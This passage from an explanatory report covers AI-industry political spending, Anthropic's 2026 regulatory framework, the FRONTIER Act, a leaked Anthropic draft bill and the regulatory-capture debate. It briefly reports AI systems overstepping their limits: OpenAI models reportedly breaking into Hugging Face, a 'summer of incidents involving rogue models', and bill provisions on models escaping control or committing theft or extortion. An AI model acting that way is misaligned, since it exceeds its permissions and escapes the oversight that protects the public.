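White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. That count combines the two industries, so it doesn't show how the AI groups did alone. Leading the Future's biggest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

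Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, including Public First's own, as Democrats won both houses of Congress. The simplest explanation is that voters turned against Republicans. AI may not have mattered much to their choice. It ranked 29th out of 39 issues in one poll of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites.

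Election results also don't measure the spending's influence on other politicians, which is the effect Fairshake's imitators most wanted. Kovacevich said that much of this spending is meant to signal to them that a group will punish or protect them. A legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. Fiefia and Lasher were evidently not deterred, but people who keep fighting in public are the easiest to find, so these two examples cannot show that nobody was deterred.

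Leading the Future's clearest connection to the text of a law is its lobbying of Hochul over the RAISE Act in 2025, before any of these votes. At that point its campaign against Bores had barely begun and it still had most of its money, but a governor who expects to face a well-funded opponent may make concessions before that opponent spends anything.

Kovacevich also thought that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not pushed for state AI laws. He represents an industry group that opposed some of those laws, and the network's investors had their own reasons to fight regulation. If he is even partly right, Anthropic's advocacy helped create the best-funded opposition that later bills faced.

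## Illinois, Congress and Anthropic's own draft bill in 2026

In June 2026, after years of asking mainly for transparency laws, Anthropic proposed giving governments the power to block dangerous AI models. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Advocates of AI safety laws called the draft weaker than a bill already before Congress. The leak let outsiders compare Anthropic's private requests with its published policy.

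### From transparency to binding rules

Amodei had previously thought it was too early for detailed safety rules, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take and a law written in 2024 might have burdened companies while missing the worst risks. On 10 June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this had changed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws convinced him that AI now mattered to national security. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that fell short.

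Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of that in California's SB 53, and the spending test would cover a well-funded company that has no product yet. Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

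Each developer would also hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. Anthropic warned that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases.

On some points, Anthropic had come to favor stricter rules for itself. In 2024 it had asked California to protect only a developer's direct employees as whistleblowers, while the framework would also protect contractors. The framework's fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic still wanted 15 days to report a safety incident.

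The framework gives lawmakers several options for blocking a model. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit this power, such as making the agency go to court.

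In the framework, Anthropic asks Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a rigorous federal law that matches or exceeds the strongest measures the company proposed. Even then, the federal law should displace state rules only on the subjects it regulates, and courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) contrasted this request with President Trump's call for a law that would supersede state rules. Anthropic was asking for much more than it had a year earlier, when Amodei was willing to accept preemption in return for a federal transparency standard.

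Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

OpenAI had published a federal plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Later, in the December reply that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support tests and audits that could stop a release, and that it did so without particular pressure.

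### Illinois and the other states

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

Anthropic lists SB 315 among the laws it has advocated for. In June, Amodei credited the company with helping to pass it, and in December he claimed a key role in what he considers the strongest law in the country. He didn't name a clause that Anthropic had asked for or a vote it had changed, so the claim is plausible but hard to test. Anthropic's support suggests a change of mind about audits, which were Amodei's largest remaining worry about SB 1047 in August 2024.

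OpenAI also welcomed the Illinois law, but its praise does not reveal what it asked for while Illinois legislators were writing the bill.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If so, large developers may have influenced state law more through their existing practices than through lobbying.

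Amodei also wrote in December that SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He did not name the bills or say that any had passed, and none appears to have become law by the summer. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) named the states as California, New York and Illinois. Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah, which the White House pressed him to drop, fits Amodei's account but does not show what Anthropic did to support the bill.

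### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, six days before Anthropic published its framework, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called the draft one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both frontier safety and preemption.

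Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also had rules on incident reports, whistleblowers and independent evaluators. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years.

DLA Piper noted that the draft defined development as anything a developer does before deploying a model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, such as with rules on companion chatbots. But the preemption clause covered more than catastrophic risk, and Roll Call reported that it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state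 attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call noted that the bill drew no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Preemption drew immediate criticism. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but still thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

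### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described as part of the same project. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three groups. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that over three years has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that the company follows it.

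The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies are in this group.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not set. The Under Secretary would also license evaluators and would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. The evaluator could keep its licence if it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

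The evaluator must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were one in 100, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but any version of the test requires estimating the probability, and an evaluator could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

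The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer uses it only internally. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could face ten years in prison.

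FRONTIER's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

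In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King praised the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing into the statute technical standards that could become outdated. In its essay, the Canary Institute was also favourable but found gaps. The sponsors had dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, and the new agency would have no power to demand documents after an incident. The bill also does not specify whether preemption would survive if a court struck down the federal duties. If a company persuaded a court that compulsory disclosure violates free speech, the public could be left with neither federal nor state rules.

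### Did Anthropic influence FRONTIER?

Several changes between the June draft and FRONTIER match Anthropic's framework, which came out between the two. Anthropic had written that preemption should cover only the "specific frontier governance functions" that Congress chose to occupy. Trahan's office wrote in its summary that FRONTIER "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The sponsors also added a test based on AI spending, which uses Anthropic's $1 billion figure but counts three years of spending instead of one. They also gave the government power to stop a model. Anthropic had called for that power in June and said that no proposal then in Congress contained it.

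The wording on preemption is the best evidence of influence, because it is unusual and came six weeks after Anthropic's. But Carson, Bullock and others had also attacked the broader clause, so the sponsors had other reasons to narrow it. The emergency power may have been a response to the news. The Canary Institute's essay describes the sponsors as watching the same events as everyone else that week, when the public was learning how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

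Other changes went against Anthropic's proposals. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days, which Anthropic had recommended, to 72 hours, and the whistleblower rules it supported were dropped. FRONTIER also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Anthropic had wanted the same restriction in California in 2024, but warned in its 2026 framework that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time.

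### The draft that leaked

Like FRONTIER, Anthropic's own bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would rely on outside evaluators and override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim described its terms, which the table compares with those of Anthropic's June framework and FRONTIER.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
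|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluators | Published standards and possibly licences | Government licence, which officials can revoke | Registration and self-certification, with no set standards |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
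| Procedure for blocking | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| Agency's power to set standards | Yes, with safeguards against overreach | Yes, for safety frameworks and evaluators | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
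| Preemption | Only in return for a rigorous federal law, and only on the subjects it covers | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same subjects, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Security | A programme covering the whole development environment, with regular tests | Developers describe how they protect model weights | Stronger than FRONTIER, in Hashim's view |
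| Automated AI research | One of four named risks | No specific provision | Specific provisions |

The two bills' grounds for blocking a model are more similar than some headlines suggested. Both use the figures of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, which also appear in SB 53, although TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) made them sound like Anthropic's invention. FRONTIER covers more dangers than Anthropic's bill, adding chemical and nuclear weapons, and models that commit acts such as theft or extortion without human oversight.

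The procedures differ much more. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new model poses an imminent risk because it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Either bill would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. FRONTIER would let the Secretary suspend the model that day and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the department to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and the model would remain available until the court ordered otherwise.

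This also fits poorly with Amodei's comparison to aviation. A manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before a new type of airliner carries passengers, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the government to prove that a model was dangerous. FRONTIER does not require approval before release either, but it lets the government act first in an emergency.

Hashim disliked the draft as a whole but thought it improved on FRONTIER in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The rules on automated research could matter a great deal. FRONTIER covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally, but has no specific provisions on AI systems that help build their successors. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven research.

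### What the critics objected to

Bullock concentrated on the evaluators, arguing that without licences or standards they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The draft let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Under FRONTIER, companies would still choose their evaluators, so the incentive would remain, but an evaluator that approved dangerous models could lose its licence and its business. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this criticism because it had warned of the same problem in its own framework four months earlier.

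Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law, because states could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk. He may be right, but it is uncertain how readily a state court would grant such an order today.

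Hashim's main complaint was that only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or safe models, and states would have lost the power to fill the gap. Anthropic's own leaders expect AI to improve very quickly, so it was odd for them to propose a law that only a new act of Congress could change. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law preempting many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim also objected to the timing. He thought Congress was ready for a stronger bill than FRONTIER after a summer of incidents involving rogue models, but Anthropic had offered a weaker one.

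He concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Hashim quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the company was more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had some reason to fear arbitrary decisions, since export controls had forced it to suspend two models a few months earlier. FRONTIER's sponsors seem to have shared part of this concern. Their bill limits the government's discretion by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require the government to win in court before restricting a model.

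### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic first defended the draft, and TechSpot quoted a spokesperson as saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within three days of the leak, the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, called the preemption language "not precise enough". He said Anthropic had turned its framework into legislative text for a small number of congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Hashim reported that Cimino suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

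Mowshowitz objected that when a company circulates a bill, lawmakers understand that the company is asking for that bill, even if it would prefer something stronger. A weak draft can therefore make lawmakers think they need to demand less.

According to Terry, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. In it, he proposed five elements for federal or state legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems in a repeating cycle), and control over the pace of the most advanced work. The speed limits went beyond anything in the June framework, but Amodei still considered a complete pause neither possible nor desirable.

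About a week later, in the reply that 凤凰网 translated, he said that Anthropic would support these five elements and that federal law should serve mainly as a floor. This position would mostly let states go further than federal law, whereas under the June framework a strong enough federal law could still have stopped them from doing so on some subjects.

Amodei also said he had told his staff to go ahead with the draft that leaked to show that Anthropic meant what it said in public. He said he had not intended it as a complete programme, or even as the starting point for negotiations over AI law in 2027, and that Anthropic was still working out how to turn his newer ideas about pace into legislation.

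He took responsibility for two mistakes: the company had packaged the text so that it looked like a finished bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because Anthropic was not seriously trying to pass it. If it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington, much as he had worked on SB 1047. He maintained that Anthropic asks for the same things in every setting.

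### Did the draft match Anthropic's public policy?

The draft followed the framework in one respect. It used going to court, which the framework had listed as one way to limit an agency's power. Amodei has openly defended this approach, arguing that officials who must justify their decisions tend to be more rigorous.

The draft fell short of the framework in other ways too. Anthropic had publicly recommended standards for evaluators and left room for an agency to update the rules. It had also suggested that a significant risk of catastrophe could be enough to block a model, while the draft required an imminent risk. Above all, it had said that Congress should preempt state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. By that standard, Anthropic should have opposed its own draft. The draft would also have overridden SB 315, which Amodei is proud of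 helping to pass. Illinois' governor had signed that law three months earlier.

Amodei attributes the problems to haste. As chief executive of a large company, he plausibly did not read a text meant for a few congressional offices. But haste does not explain why the main departures from the framework gave the government less power over developers. The drafters wrote demanding rules on security and automated research, so they were able to write such provisions when they wanted to.

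Another possible explanation is political caution. Republicans controlled Congress and the President wanted preemption, so Anthropic's staff may have written what they thought could pass. Amodei describes the company's approach to SB 1047 and SB 53 in similar terms. However, FRONTIER already had sponsors from both parties and was stronger on evaluators and on blocking models, so Anthropic could have proposed adding its security and research provisions to that bill.

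Outside pressure seems to have changed Anthropic's position quickly. Before the leak, the company was showing lawmakers a broad preemption clause. Within three days of the leak, it promised to revise the clause, and by December its chief executive wanted federal law to be mainly a floor. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, which may have made a stronger law look more achievable and a concession on preemption less necessary. But the promise came before the election, so the criticism probably caused at least that part of the change.

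The critics could respond only because someone leaked the draft. The leak showed that Anthropic's published framework was not a reliable guide to the text that congressional offices received. Amodei says most of the company's policy work is private, and one leaked document is not enough to tell whether its other requests are closer to its published positions.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

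SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act both take effect at the start of 2027. The federal bills have made less progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists FRONTIER as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

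The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, but its sponsors turned the part on frontier oversight into a bill, FRONTIER. Anthropic's text was a private proposal with no bill number. Amodei wrote in December that he was not sure the company would draft legislation again, and that it might do better to offer members of Congress an informal framework for their own bills. He expected to be personally involved in the debates in Congress and the states over the following months. If the next Congress passes a preemption clause like FRONTIER's before 2028, the clause could override Illinois' audit requirement before the first audit.

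## The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture against Anthropic began as a reply to a conference talk by Clark, one of the company's co-founders. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published in his newsletter on 13 October 2025, Clark (2025) wrote that AI systems were "true creatures" rather than simple machines, and that he was "deeply afraid". He proposed mild remedies, asking the public to force companies like Anthropic to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

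David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark's talk had not mentioned state legislation, but Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the fight as being as much about state rules as federal ones.

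### The accusation at full strength

Anthropic sells the technology it calls dangerous. Its warnings give lawmakers a reason to act, and its expertise gives it influence over the rules they write. It already employs the testers, security staff and lawyers that safety rules require, so a new rule adds little to its costs but a great deal to a newcomer's. Legislators may overlook this advantage because a company that criticises its own product sounds disinterested. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, concluded that regulation would probably entrench Anthropic while "systematically undermining its competitors".

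Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the state offices that license American drivers. Sacks predicted long queues for model approval and a handicap in the race with China. He thought AI was too powerful to centralize.

### What Clark and Amodei said in reply

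Clark called the 2025 attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry. He hoped modest rules now would prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one he thought had held back nuclear power. Clark told Sacks, in a reply quoted by Gizmodo, that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation.

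A week after Sacks' post, Amodei replied that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of start-ups, which were among its most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to hurt start-ups in general, but it does not cover the few that train their own large models and compete with Anthropic. A company could gain by helping the start-ups that buy from it while obstructing those that compete with it.

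In August 2026 Amodei made a broader defence on X. He said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that institutions such as courts can spread power instead of concentrating it. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed this on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power to build them.

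He overstated two details. He wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold, but the law still imposes some basic duties on smaller frontier developers. He also said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold, but its July 2024 letter accepted the $100 million figure. He may have been thinking of private talks.

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, the investor who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, noted that people who want AI to develop faster benefit from dismissing safety talk as a commercial tactic. The rules themselves are therefore better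 evidence about regulatory capture than either side's claims about the other's motives.

### How economists explain capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit. He thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry by new competitors. His examples included the federal aviation board, which had not allowed any new major airline since 1938, and interstate trucking, where the number of licensed companies kept falling although the freight they carried grew immensely.

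Stigler also showed how to look for capture in the details of a rule. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck damages a road equally in both cases, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways, which competed with trucks that ran between stations. But across all the states, Stigler found that those with better roads allowed heavier trucks, so legislators had apparently also considered the public's interest in its highways.

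Part of Stigler's theory complicates Anthropic's defence. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they usually get a share of the benefits of regulation. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. An exemption for small companies can therefore be a concession made to secure a rule that mainly serves large ones.

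*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might want a rule that costs it money. Suppose a leading company sells a service for $10, and a new safety standard adds 50 cents to its costs but $3 to those of its smaller rivals. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up to $11, the leader earns 50 cents more on every sale. If the price rises only to $10.20, the leader loses 30 cents. The strategy depends on the rule costing rivals considerably more than it costs the leader. The paper notes that a compulsory product standard could exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

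Campaigners with no financial interest often help to pass rules that benefit particular businesses. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they had no competition from bars that day. Regulators were content too, since a simple ban is easy to administer. Anthropic is an unusual case because its critics accuse it of being both the moral campaigner and the business that benefits.

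Later writers have qualified Stigler. ProMarket, a site on competition policy, describes overclaiming as a core weakness of his article. The economist Sam Peltzman offered a less absolute version of the theory, in which a rule can benefit the public and still favour large firms. He gives the example of drug approval, which requires companies to prove that a medicine works but costs more than many small innovators can easily afford (Conversable Economist, 2022). The technology industry may also behave differently from airlines and railways. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that, in recent decades, technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

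### Three accusations under one name

People who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture mean different things, and some of their claims contradict each other. For example, the same rule cannot be harsh enough to ruin competitors and too weak to affect anyone. The table lists the evidence we would expect to find for each version of the charge if it were true.

| Accusation | Who should bear the cost | Who should object | What Anthropic should request |
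|---|---|---|---|
| The rules keep out small entrants | Start-ups that train models | Start-ups and their investors, while large developers approve | Low thresholds and expensive fixed duties |
| The rules hurt large rivals or open-weight developers | Companies whose practices differ most from Anthropic's | OpenAI, Google, Meta and developers that let anyone download their models | Duties that match what Anthropic already does |
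| The rules shelter all large developers from stricter ones | The public | Safety campaigners, while large developers accept the rules | Weak enforcement, and preemption of stronger state laws |

Sacks mainly makes the first accusation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the open-weight version in 2025 after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used its model. According to Fortune, he told a senator who had expressed alarm, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Hashim and other critics of the draft bill that leaked in October 2026 made an accusation close to the third.

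### What it costs to reach the threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they do not burden small developers below that threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that federal officials used the same figure in a 2023 executive order on reporting, before California adopted it.

The cost of reaching 10^26 operations in training depends on chip speed and rental price. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $139 million. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need nearly five months.

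The speed is roughly 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The $2 price assumes a large customer on a long contract. The calculation covers one successful training run and leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and earlier experiments. The result agrees fairly well with *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which puts the cost at around $100 million. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, which would bring the full cost in this example to more than $200 million.

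A company that can spend this much is not small by ordinary standards, but the price will not stay the same.

| Useful operations per second, per chip | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $139 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $1 | $69 million |
| 10^15 | $2 | $56 million |
| 2 × 10^15 | $2 | $28 million |

A start-up with $60 million for computing could not afford to reach the threshold at the prices in the first two rows, but could at those in the last two. The law would then cover the start-up, even though neither its budget nor the law's wording had changed. SB 1047 would have excluded this start-up because the bill also required a training cost of more than $100 million. At the prices in the third row, a developer could have used 1.8 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 applied.

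Computing is getting cheaper, but the leading companies keep buying more of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At the prices in the first row, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore covers the leading companies first and gradually extends to companies well behind them.

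This is already happening with Europe's threshold of 10^25. A developer could reach it for about $14 million at the same prices, and the AI Act has no revenue test to exempt small companies from its duties on systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models above this level by early 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found fewer than ten developers slightly above it at about that time. There were fewer developers than models because some companies had trained several. The claim that safety rules burden small entrants is therefore more plausible in Europe than in California, though no one has shown that Anthropic chose the European threshold.

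One solution is to base coverage on the company instead of the model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating developers that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. The spending tests in Anthropic's 2026 framework and the FRONTIER Act work this way. They can cover rich newcomers that a revenue test alone would miss, but at $1 billion they still leave out nearly all start-ups.

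### What the revenue test changes

The main duties in both SB 53 and the signed RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, though RAISE adds a few qualifications, such as an exemption for universities doing academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The start-up with the $60 million budget would not have to publish a safety framework under either law until its revenue passed $500 million.

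Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill from New York's legislature, which covered developers spending at least $100 million on computing. A clause on distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's outputs, extended the bill to some smaller models.

Amodei has claimed some credit for the revenue test, writing that Anthropic "proposed an early version of it". It did, but the $100 million threshold it suggested would have covered some younger companies that the final law exempts. Anthropic would be unlikely to have proposed any revenue test if it had wanted to keep start-ups out.

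A successful newcomer may not stay exempt for long. Amodei reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. A company growing that fast would pass $500 million while still young, but by then it could easily pay for the paperwork.

### Published estimates of the cost of compliance

Few people have tried to measure what these laws cost, and the available figures are rough. AEI, a free-market think tank, used several leading language models to estimate the work required by an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. They are not much better than an informed guess, because language models have no special expertise in compliance. At an assumed $150 an hour, the work would cost between $160,000 and $420,000, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company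 just above the $500 million threshold.

Fixed costs make rules harder on small firms. One employee is a twentieth of the staff at a 20-person start-up but a negligible share at a company with thousands of employees. The revenue threshold removes most of this difference by exempting small firms from the main duties.

In Europe, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The highest percentage presumably applies to the smallest models. At that rate, a developer that had invested $14 million would pay about $190,000. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to present the costs as small. It also made the estimate before the Code of Practice added detailed requirements for outside evaluation.

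Estimates for other kinds of law are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost some developers as much as €400,000, or 17 per cent of development costs. These estimates apply to certain AI systems and models under the Act, and are of little use for judging the burden on a frontier developer spending hundreds of millions. In the United States, Rinehart (2025) used language models to estimate that a Californian bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, would cost each affected firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. That bill could have covered ordinary businesses, since California's water board warned that even spreadsheets might trigger it.

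This distinction matters for Sacks's original accusation. He said in a December 2025 interview, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), that rules in 50 states would be hard for small companies. He is probably right about laws like AB 1018, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the laws most closely associated with Anthropic, are among the least likely to affect a small company.

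### Indirect costs for start-ups and late entrants

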